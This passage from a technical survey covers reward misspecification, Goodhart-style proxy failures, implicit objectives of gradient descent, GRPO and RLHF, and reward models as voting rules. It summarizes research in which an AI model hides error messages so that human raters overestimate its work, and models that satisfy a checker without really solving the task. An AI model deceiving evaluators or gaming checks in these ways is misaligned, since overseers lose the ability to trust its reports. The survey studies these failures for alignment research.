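$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

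of the policy's probability in any state. For a single response and a change of 0.001, that is 0.5 percent at $\alpha=0.1$, but up to 50 percent at $\alpha=0.001$. The more smoothly the policy responds, the more often it picks actions that it could have known were worse.

### Rewards that are close on average

Nobody can check a reward model on every possible text, so developers measure its average error on a sample. That average can be small even when the error on a rare response is large.

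If the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on a response that makes up a share $d$ of the data can be as large as $\varepsilon/d$. If every possible response has a share of at least $d$, no error exceeds $\varepsilon/d$, and the uniform bound limits the regret for a single response to $2\varepsilon/d$. The condition number therefore depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. This guarantee is useless in practice for long texts, because a particular text of 100 words might have a probability of $10^{-100}$, and the average error would have to be even smaller for the bound to be informative.

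For example, suppose a reward model is right about every response except one, which appears once in a million samples. That response has a true reward of 0, but the model gives it 1. The best response has a true reward of 0.9. The model's average error is one millionth, but a system that fully optimizes the model always gives the bad response and has a regret of 0.9.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves two general results. For a given data distribution that covers every state-action pair, a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, however small, some data distributions allow high regret.

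### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and leave out others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

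If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and all four start at 4, for a utility of 16. The system can first use spare resources to raise the two counted attributes to 5.8 without lowering the others. Utility reaches 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. The system then raises the counted attributes to 7.1 by reducing diversity and well-being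 to zero, and utility falls to 14.1.

The regret of 5.9 depends on how much the omitted attributes matter. If diversity and well-being had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the system would end in the same state, but the regret would be only 0.07. So an omission does not always cause large regret, even when the system optimizes its objective completely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing the proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least $u$ must be compact when the attributes' minimums are ignored. This means that the set is closed and that every attribute is bounded above and below in it. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given $u$.

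The proof uses the fact that a continuous function has a maximum on a compact set. Some state therefore has the highest proxy value among those with a utility of at least $u$. From that state, the system can again lower the omitted attribute and raise one that the proxy includes. This makes the proxy higher than in any state with a utility of at least $u$, so a system that keeps raising the proxy must end up with a utility below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

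The philosopher Sven Neth criticizes the compactness condition as both too weak and too strong. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that meets the condition. Utility is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, neither can fall below 0, the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimizing the proxy ends at about $(4.25, 0)$, where utility is lower than at a starting point of $(3,3)$ but higher than at $(2,2)$. Compactness therefore doesn't guarantee that optimizing the proxy makes things worse than they were.

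The result depends on how far beauty can fall. If its minimum were −10 instead of 0, the system would gain another 0.07 of happiness and lose 10 of beauty, and final utility would be −5.7. The conditioning is very poor in that region, because the proxy barely improves while utility falls sharply.

Neth considers the compactness condition too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some level, every state that satisfies the resource limit has at least that utility, and the set of these states isn't compact. Yet one can map the example's utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better, and the proxy still leads to the same corner.

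Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature start above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Since optimization drives omitted features to their minimum, it then ends in a worse state than it started in. The starting point $(3,3)$ meets this condition, but $(2,2)$ does not. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that no best state has every omitted feature at its minimum. It guarantees some regret (2.4 from either starting point), but not that the final state will be worse than the starting state.

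These conditions are easier to interpret than compactness, but checking them requires knowledge of the features that the designers failed to measure. Both papers also assume that raising any attribute uses up resources, but raising some attributes helps raise others. For example, a site that people trust may earn more from advertising, in which case optimizing revenue would preserve some of that trust.

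### Rare but enormous errors

Developers know that reward models are unreliable on unusual texts, so they try to keep the system close to familiar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgments, train a language model to score well on it, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

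$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q$ gives the original model's probabilities and $P$ the new ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, because enormous errors, though rare, can then be too common for the penalty to work. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

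The proof raises the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down the probabilities of all other scores. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score, because scores above $t$ now occur with probability $c/t$. If their original probability was $q(t)$, the KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{q(t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ increases.

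The table compares a heavy tail with an exponential one for $c=10$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if $q(t)=t^{-2}$ | KL divergence if $q(t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain 10 points of reward while remaining almost indistinguishable from the original model, and the gain can be made arbitrarily large by also increasing $c$. If the intended utility has a light tail, the same closeness guarantees that the policy's true utility stays near the original model's, so the reward can grow without limit while the true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to models that write one token at a time, if the reward depends only on the finished text.

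This failure requires errors of unlimited size, so it doesn't contradict the uniform bound. If rewards span a range of 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. A divergence of 0.01 then allows a change of at most about 0.07. Developers can enforce such a range by clipping the rewards, but clipping can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true objective includes rare, enormous gains and losses.

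The theorem proves that bad policies with a tiny penalty exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to show that weaker ones are not enough. In it, true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors average out to zero at every level of true utility and have light tails. But almost all outcomes with extremely high measured scores have a true utility between −1 and 1, because a large error is much more likely than a large true utility. Kwa and colleagues state that the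 average true utility of these outcomes tends to 0, but calculating it gives 1, because selection favors the top of that interval. In either case, stricter selection eventually stops producing better outcomes.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to normally distributed. The distribution for random strings was less clear but consistent with a light tail. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these inputs 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Optimizing reward models too hard still lowers true performance in experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true utility.

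### Errors in a model of human beliefs

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest parallel to an ill-conditioned linear system. It studies feedback from people who judge an AI system without seeing everything it does. For example, a software assistant installing a program can hide error messages, so a person who sees no errors in the log must guess whether the installation worked.

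People in this model compare what they believe happened. Let $G$ list the true value of each possible course of events, and let each row of the matrix $B$ contain a person's beliefs about what happened, given one possible observation. Their feedback determines $BG$, the expected value given each observation, up to a constant. Ordinary RLHF treats these expected values as true values and therefore rewards behavior that looks good. Lang and colleagues prove that if this leads to a suboptimal policy, then people overestimate that policy's value more than they would the best policy's, or the policy gives up value to keep people from underestimating it.

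A learning system that knew $B$ could do better by inverting it to solve for $G$. Suppose a clean installation is worth 1 and a faulty one 0. A short log makes the person 51 percent sure the installation was clean, and a long log makes the person 49 percent sure, so the expected values are 0.51 and 0.49. The system divides the 0.02 gap between these values by the 0.02 difference in beliefs and correctly gets 1, the difference in value between the outcomes.

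| Assumed beliefs for the short and long logs | Inferred advantage of a clean installation |
|---|---|
| 51% and 49% (correct) | 1 |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 2 |
| 49% and 51% | −1 |

An error of half a percentage point doubles the inferred advantage, and an error of two points reverses it, so the system learns to prefer faulty installations. The inferred advantage is this sensitive because the two rows of $B$ are nearly identical, like the nearly parallel lines in the linear system at the start, and $B$ has a condition number of 50.

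For an invertible square matrix, Lang and colleagues prove that if the assumed beliefs differ from the true ones by at most $\rho$ in matrix norm, and $\rho$ is at most $1/(2\|B^{-1}\|)$, the inferred value of any policy is off by at most

$$2\rho\,\|B\|\,\|B^{-1}\|^2\,\|G\|.$$

In the second row of the table, this bound allows an error of 50, although the actual error is at most 0.5. We can tighten the bound. If the assumed matrix is $B+\Delta$, the error in the inferred values is exactly $-(B+\Delta)^{-1}\Delta G$, whose length is at most $2\rho\,\|B^{-1}\|\,\|G\|$. The new bound is 1 in the example and grows in proportion to the condition number instead of its square.

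If the person's beliefs were the same for both logs, no calculation could recover the difference. Lang and colleagues show that this can happen in their installation example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The feedback determines only the average value of the two outcomes, so it is compatible with any reward for hiding errors, however high. The structure of the problem sometimes helps, because the value of a course of events must be the sum of the rewards for its individual states. In small simulations with four settings, a learner that used the correct beliefs found the best policy in three, and ordinary RLHF found it in none.

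### Stronger optimization and harmless errors

Many of these failures get worse as optimization gets stronger. The recommendation system did well until it ran out of spare resources, and weakening the entropy bonus made behavior more sensitive to small errors. These examples do not establish that optimization itself worsens conditioning.

In these theorems, the harm from an error in the reward depends on the kind of error. If the reward being optimized is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere, regret is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, however hard the system optimizes. If errors are independent and have light tails, stronger optimization can increase true utility. Without such assumptions, a stronger optimizer can reach more policies, including those for which the reward is most wrong.

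The way a system learns also affects which errors it exploits. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust a model in small steps toward higher average reward. It analyzes a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and rewards between −1 and 1. If the proxy is wrong only about responses that the initial model rarely gives, then for a while training on the proxy produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, because a response's effect on each step is proportional to its probability.

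How long this lasts depends on how rare the responses are. To guarantee that the two policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$, the combined initial probability of the misjudged responses must be at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ is the length of the longest vector of features that represents a response. With $\Delta$ and $B$ equal to 1 and a tolerance of 1 percent, the limit is about one in a million at $T=1$ and one in 24 billion at $T=2$. The guarantee thus weakens very quickly as training continues, although the actual damage may grow more slowly. This also puts the earlier one-in-a-million response in perspective. An exact optimizer would choose it immediately, but gradient training might barely make it more common for a long time.

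An error in the objective can help if it undervalues a mediocre response that would otherwise stall training. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the initial model gives them 0.1, 10 and 89.9 percent of the time. Policy gradient training strengthens a response at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. The average is −0.82, so training initially strengthens the mediocre response about 90 times as fast as the best one. The model soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, and training stalls because the model rarely tries anything better.

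If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training moves straight toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time when the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that strengthening one response doesn't directly strengthen another. If the best and mediocre responses have similar features, training on one also strengthens the other, and the mediocre response may do no harm.

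This error of 1.8 is nearly as large as the range of rewards allows, but it leaves the best response unchanged, so the exact optimum has no regret. A large distance between objectives is therefore weak evidence that training will go badly. The same is true of a large STARC distance, which guarantees only that a harmful change of policy is possible, and training might not make that change.

Giving a bad response a mediocre reward can stall training even if the best response still scores higher. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, a model given half credit for each could learn only the easy one, while a model rewarded only for satisfying both could learn both. In other runs with unequal constraints, however, half credit worked and rewarding only full success failed.

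Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Ignoring errors that are harmless under their theory usually improved the predictions, but their correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

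## Derivations of the objective a training algorithm follows

A training algorithm doesn't follow its loss exactly, because it takes steps of finite size, estimates the loss from samples of data and may stop early. Researchers have derived modified objectives that some of these algorithms follow exactly or almost exactly. For gradient descent, they call this derivation backward error analysis.

### Modified equations

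Backward error analysis comes from the study of differential equations, which specify how fast something changes at each moment. A computer approximates the solution in discrete steps, so the points it computes drift away from the true solution. The analyst looks for a different equation whose exact solution passes through those points.

Nearly identical equations can have solutions that end up far apart. In *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, Corless (2025) solved the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, at two accuracy settings. By time 50, the two solutions had no digits in common. Each was an exact solution of the Lorenz equations with a small, time-varying term added, never larger than 0.00016 in one case and 0.000024 in the other, and plots of the two paths looked the same. The position at a given time is very sensitive to small changes in the equations, even though the overall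 shape of the path is not.

The method of modified equations finds a formula for the push. In gradient descent, each step changes a model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss $L$ fastest:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_n),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As $\eta$ shrinks toward zero, the steps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow, $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$, where the dot means rate of change. With finite steps, gradient descent is only a crude numerical method for following this flow.

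Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a correction $f_1$ such that the flow $\dot\theta = -\nabla L + \eta f_1$ stays closer to the steps. If the flow runs for time $\eta$, it arrives at

$$\theta - \eta\,\nabla L + \eta^2\big(f_1 + \tfrac12 H\,\nabla L\big) + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The term with $H$ appears because the slope changes along the way. A gradient step has no $\eta^2$ term, so the bracket must be zero, and $f_1 = -\tfrac12 H\,\nabla L$. This is the same as $-\tfrac14\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the corrected flow runs downhill on the modified loss

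$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

One gradient step differs from this flow by an amount proportional to $\eta^3$, compared with $\eta^2$ for the flow on $L$ itself. The added term, which nobody put into the loss, penalizes steep regions.

The flow has to match the steps from every starting point, which determines each correction in turn. There is therefore no smallest change to search for, as there is with a linear system.

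### A check on a quadratic loss

For the loss $L = \tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ with curvature $\lambda = 2$ and step size $\eta = 0.1$, the gradient is $2\theta$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8. Over a time of 0.1, gradient flow on a quadratic with curvature $c$ multiplies $\theta$ by $e^{-0.1c}$. The exact effective curvature is the value of $c$ that makes these factors equal, $c = -\ln(0.8)/0.1 \approx 2.231$. The modified loss, $\tfrac12(\lambda + \tfrac12\eta\lambda^2)\,\theta^2$, has curvature 2.2. Starting from $\theta = 1$, ten steps of gradient descent reach 0.107, while over the same time the flow reaches 0.111 on the modified loss and 0.135 on the original loss.

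Both losses have their minimum at zero. Barrett and Dherin point out that $L$ and $\tilde L$ always share their global minima, because the penalty vanishes wherever the gradient does. The penalty also doesn't help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum. It matters because large networks have many equally good minima, and the penalty changes the path that determines which one training reaches.

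Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies two weights, $a$ and $b$. If the target is 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, and every pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly. Gradient flow never changes $a^2-b^2$, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by $1-\eta^2(1-ab)^2$. Starting from $(3, 0)$, gradient flow ends where $a^2+b^2$ is 9.22, while gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ ends at 9.13. That sum is the curvature of the loss across the curve of minima, so gradient descent ends at a slightly flatter minimum. In tests on image classifiers, they found that larger steps led to flatter minima and higher accuracy on new images. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also raised accuracy, which is evidence that the penalty itself helps.

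### Random batches of data

In practice, most training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived its modified loss for training that uses each of $m$ batches once, in random order. Averaged over the possible orders, the weights follow

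$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k\|^2,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on batch $k$. The individual gradients needn't vanish where their average does, so the minimum can move.

For example, suppose one batch has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and another has $\tfrac32(\theta+1)^2$. Their average is lowest at $\theta = -0.5$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the modified loss is lowest at about −0.533, and the average position of SGD settles at −0.541, so the modified loss accounts for most of the shift. If some weights fit every example perfectly, all the batch gradients vanish there and the minimum does not move. The derivation assumes that $\eta m$ is small, and Smith and colleagues concede that this is an extreme approximation, because real training runs have many batches.

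*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar modified loss on networks trained to copy their input, with random noise added to the training targets. In the simplest version, two weights multiply the input in turn, and any pair with product 1 copies it correctly. SGD quickly reached such a pair, then drifted slowly along the curve of such pairs to $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The average squared gradient at a pair $(a, 1/a)$ is $4(a^2 + 1/a^2)$, which is 17 at $(2, 0.5)$ and has its minimum, 8, at the two points where SGD stopped. Networks with matrices instead of single weights also came close to the predictions. One prediction is that if the noise has 16 times the variance in one direction as in another, the first layer will stretch that direction twice as much.

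All these solutions compute the same function, so the extra term determined how the network computes its output without changing that output. The solution that training reached also depended on how the network was parameterized. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two, which left the set of possible functions unchanged, training drove all the weights to zero and the input passed straight through.

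The correction also depends on the algorithm. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies backward error analysis to Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The paper finds that Adam's correction involves the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the sum of their squares, and that it usually hinders the reduction of the absolute slopes. Therefore, not every finite-step method favors flat regions.

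### Steps that overshoot

The steps no longer match a smooth flow when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 0.6$, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −0.2, so the weights go from 1 to −0.2 to 0.04. No flow on a fixed loss can pass through these points, because it would have to cross zero moving left and later cross it moving right, and such a flow has only one direction at each point. This failure doesn't show in the formula for the modified loss, which still gives a curvature of 3.2.

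Neural networks often train in this regime. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes experiments in which the sharpness of the loss, its largest curvature in any direction, rises during training to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. At that sharpness, gradient descent on a quadratic loss stops converging and bounces back and forth forever. But in networks, the loss continues to fall on average while the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction.

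Regis and Chewi therefore track the midpoint of two successive positions and the square of half the difference between them, instead of the individual steps. The square stays the same when the difference changes sign. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1, for example, the midpoint is always 0 and the squared half-difference is always 1. Both quantities vary slowly enough for a smooth flow to describe them. The name comes from picturing the two positions as the ends of a rod.

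The loss $\tfrac{21}{2}w^2 - \tfrac14 w^4$ shows why the oscillations can stay bounded. At $\eta = 0.1$, the curvature of 21 at the center exceeds the threshold $2/\eta = 20$, so small oscillations around it grow. The quartic term limits this growth by reducing the slope away from the center. At $w = 1$ the slope is 20 instead of 21, so one step moves $w$ to −1 and the next moves it back to 1. Rod Flow predicts this rod length exactly.

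To leading order, the midpoint $\bar w$ moves downhill on the average of the loss at the two ends,

$$\tfrac12\big[L(\bar w+\delta) + L(\bar w-\delta)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is half the rod. One could call this the objective that training follows at the edge of stability, but it isn't a fixed function of the weights, because $\delta$ changes during training. In tests on three small networks, including a two-layer transformer, Rod Flow stayed far closer to gradient descent than ordinary gradient flow did. It was about as accurate as Central Flow, an earlier model of the same oscillations. Regis and Chewi started these comparisons only after the turbulent onset of the oscillations, since no smooth equation can follow the sudden jumps that occur then. They also leave open why sharpness rises in the first place.

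### Penalties estimated from trained weights

Most training methods are too complicated for such derivations. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the change to the loss from data instead. They assume that the trained weights $\hat\theta$ exactly minimize $L + R$, where $R$ is an unknown penalty. At such a minimum the slopes must cancel:

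$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) = -\nabla L(\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side can be computed, so one can choose a family of penalties, such as multiples of the sum of squared weights, and find the member whose gradient matches it best. Gratton and colleagues allowed any linear term that cancels the gradient, while Rudoler and colleagues in effect ask whether a plausible penalty can cancel it, which makes the latter calculation resemble a structured backward error.

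Suppose the loss is $(\theta-3)^2$, and training starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1 and stops after eight steps. The weight is then about 2.50 and the slope of the loss is −1.01. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss would put the minimum at this weight if $\mu$ were 1.01/2.50, or about 0.40. After twenty steps, the same calculation gives a $\mu$ of about 0.023. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a penalty on large weights, and the penalty shrinks as training continues.

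Rudoler and colleagues first tried to recover penalties they had added to the loss. Their estimates were accurate for penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties changed the weights too little to be recovered accurately, and very strong ones drove so many weights toward zero that two kinds of penalty became hard to tell apart. By measuring how the steps of gradient descent departed from gradient flow, they also recovered the penalty Barrett and Dherin had derived.

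Rudoler and colleagues tested linear regression with early stopping, where the penalty is in theory described by a symmetric $10\times10$ matrix with 55 independent entries. One training run supplies only 10 equations, so they combined ten runs on different data and recovered the matrix. They also fitted a simpler penalty with 10 entries to a single run. This penalty differed from the theoretical one, but retraining with it, without early stopping, produced exactly the same weights.

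An estimated penalty can therefore reproduce a model without being the one that theory assigns to the training method. In the one-weight example, a penalty of $1.01\,|\theta|$ explains the weight as well as the quadratic one. Any two penalties with the same slope at the final weights are indistinguishable. Rudoler and colleagues also note that matching slopes doesn't guarantee a minimum, which requires the right curvature as well.

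Their results for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, were much weaker. Earlier theory treats dropout in linear models as a penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a penalty of this kind to classifiers of handwritten digits, but it explained only a small part of the remaining slope. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty instead of dropout didn't match the original accuracy on new data. In narrow networks the estimated penalty did rise at high dropout rates, as expected, but this family of penalties couldn't capture all of dropout's effect.

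### Rewards for correct answers

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model produces several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an update makes some answers more likely. Algorithms differ in how much weight they give each answer. Their designers usually justify the weights as a way to reduce random noise in the updates, but *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) proves that the weights also change the objective.

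Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Davis and Recht show that the expected update is the gradient of $h(p)$, averaged over the questions, for some increasing function $h$ that depends on the algorithm. Basic REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so $h(p) = p$. Rejection sampling averages over only the correct answers, which divides the update by roughly $p$. Since $1/p$ is the derivative of $\log p$, $h(p)$ is close to $\log p$.

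GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$h'(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt p.$$

The slope $h'(p)$ is the value of a small increase in the success rate. The table compares that value for a question the model solves 1 percent of the time and one it solves half the time.

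| Algorithm | Ratio with unlimited answers per question | With 64 answers | With 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 50 | 24 | 3.9 |

The last two columns use Davis and Recht's formulas for finite groups and omit the small constant that GRPO implementations add to the standard deviation. The emphasis on hard questions shrinks in small groups because, in a group of eight, there is a 92 percent chance that every attempt at the harder question fails, and such a group produces no update. The number of answers per question therefore affects the objective as well as the noise.

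If the model is flexible enough, answering every question correctly is the global optimum of all these objectives. Their optima differ when the model has to make trade-offs. Suppose a limited model can either raise its success on one question from 1 to 2 percent or raise it on another from 50 to 60 percent. The logarithm rises by 0.69 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so rejection sampling favors the harder question. REINFORCE and GRPO favor the easier one. If the designers want as many correct answers as possible, rejection sampling makes the worse choice even when it follows its own objective perfectly. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself.

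### Where GRPO settles

GRPO usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which policies are stationary, meaning that further training would leave them unchanged. In ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, a relation that one can also invert to read an implicit reward from a trained policy. A stationary policy of GRPO instead satisfies, for every response it might give,

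$$\pi(y)\left(1 - \frac{A(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $A(y)$ is the average normalized advantage of response $y$ over the policy's other responses. The form differs partly because GRPO's penalty behaves like the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged. Its designers based the penalty on a formula for estimating the usual divergence, but the formula has a different gradient.

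Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one 1 percent of the time. Let $\beta$ be 0.04, a default value in one widely used software library.

| Difference in reward | Probability of the better answer, RLHF | Probability of the better answer, GRPO with large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 99.8% |

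Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference, so only the order of the rewards matters. This makes small errors in the reward much more harmful. In the earlier length-penalty example, sound solutions scored 0.001 lower than correct answers with invented justifications. If a model gave only these two kinds of response, this difference would barely affect training under RLHF with $\beta = 0.04$, but under GRPO it would have as much effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Groups that also contain wrong answers have a larger spread of rewards, which reduces the effect. The calculation leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy.

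Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes right-or-wrong rewards with a KL penalty. In each round, the weights on correct and wrong answers depend on the success rate from the round before, so the objective changes as that rate changes. If the reference model succeeds 10 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1, exactly maximizing each round's objective takes the success rate to 76 percent, then 53, and finally about 45. Mroueh proves that any rate at which the process settles is higher than the reference model's, but as this example shows, the rate can still fall from one round to the next.

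### Preference learning as an election

The reward model in RLHF has its own effective objective. Developers usually fit the model to comparisons by many people, assuming that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their scores. People disagree, so one set of scores can't represent everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by the average probability that people prefer them to the alternatives.

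Fitting adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate equals the observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

The result can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, but B has the highest Borda count if all three appear equally often in the comparisons, because everyone prefers B to C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* extends the theorem to any distribution of comparison responses. Then A ranks first if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and B ranks first if C makes up more. Developers can thus change the effective objective by adding a response that nobody ranks first to the comparisons.

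Borda count can also differ from average benefit. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant that advises students on college may mention the Pell Grant, a program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from the mention, while the rest gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is 1.2, but the mention loses 80 percent of comparisons. If low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be identical. No algorithm could use this data to distinguish the two cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't always recover the ranking by average benefit. Fitted scores do produce that ranking if disagreement is only random noise with the same distribution for every response.

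Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained on comparisons for helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52 percent of the time, one trained on comparisons for harmlessness 4 percent, and one trained on both 25 percent. Training on both averaged the two standards and hid where they disagreed. To expose that disagreement, the researchers trained models to estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of the range. The best of these models preferred the harmful response 13 percent of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

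### Features that always agree in training

An effective objective, as defined at the start, ranks behaviors. The modified losses for gradient descent instead rank settings of a network's weights by their performance on training data, which doesn't determine how the network behaves on other inputs.

Suppose a model scores computer programs with $a x_1 + b x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the program works, $x_2$ is 1 if it passes its tests, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data the two features are always equal, and the target is their common value, so every pair of weights with $a + b = 1$ fits perfectly. Every gradient depends only on $a + b$, so the penalties derived by Barrett and Dherin and by Smith and colleagues are also the same for all these pairs.

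Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays constant. Starting from $(0.8, 0)$ it ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$, and starting from $(0, 0.8)$ it ends at $(0.1, 0.9)$. The first model gives a score of 0.1 to a program that passes the tests without working, and the second gives it 0.9. The two models have the same training loss and the same modified loss, but an agent that maximized the second model's score would have little reason to prefer a real repair to a fake one. An explicit penalty on squared weights would select $(0.5, 0.5)$ from the solutions with equal loss, regardless of which feature the designers care about.

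Knowing the exact objective of the reward-based algorithms doesn't remove this ambiguity. GRPO's objective depends on how often the checker accepts the model's answers to training questions. Two models with the same success rates therefore score the same, even if one solves the problems and the other has learned a pattern that happens to satisfy the checker. The two may behave differently on new questions. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization when a system remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

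## Controlled experiments with a known proxy and a known true objective

To find out how much a wrong objective worsens results in practice, researchers train systems for which they know both the true objective and the proxy being optimized. They can then compare the difference between the two with the resulting drop in performance on the true objective. The experiments below measure that difference by an angle, a correlation or an error rate, and none of them computes a backward error.

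### Two objectives that agree in training

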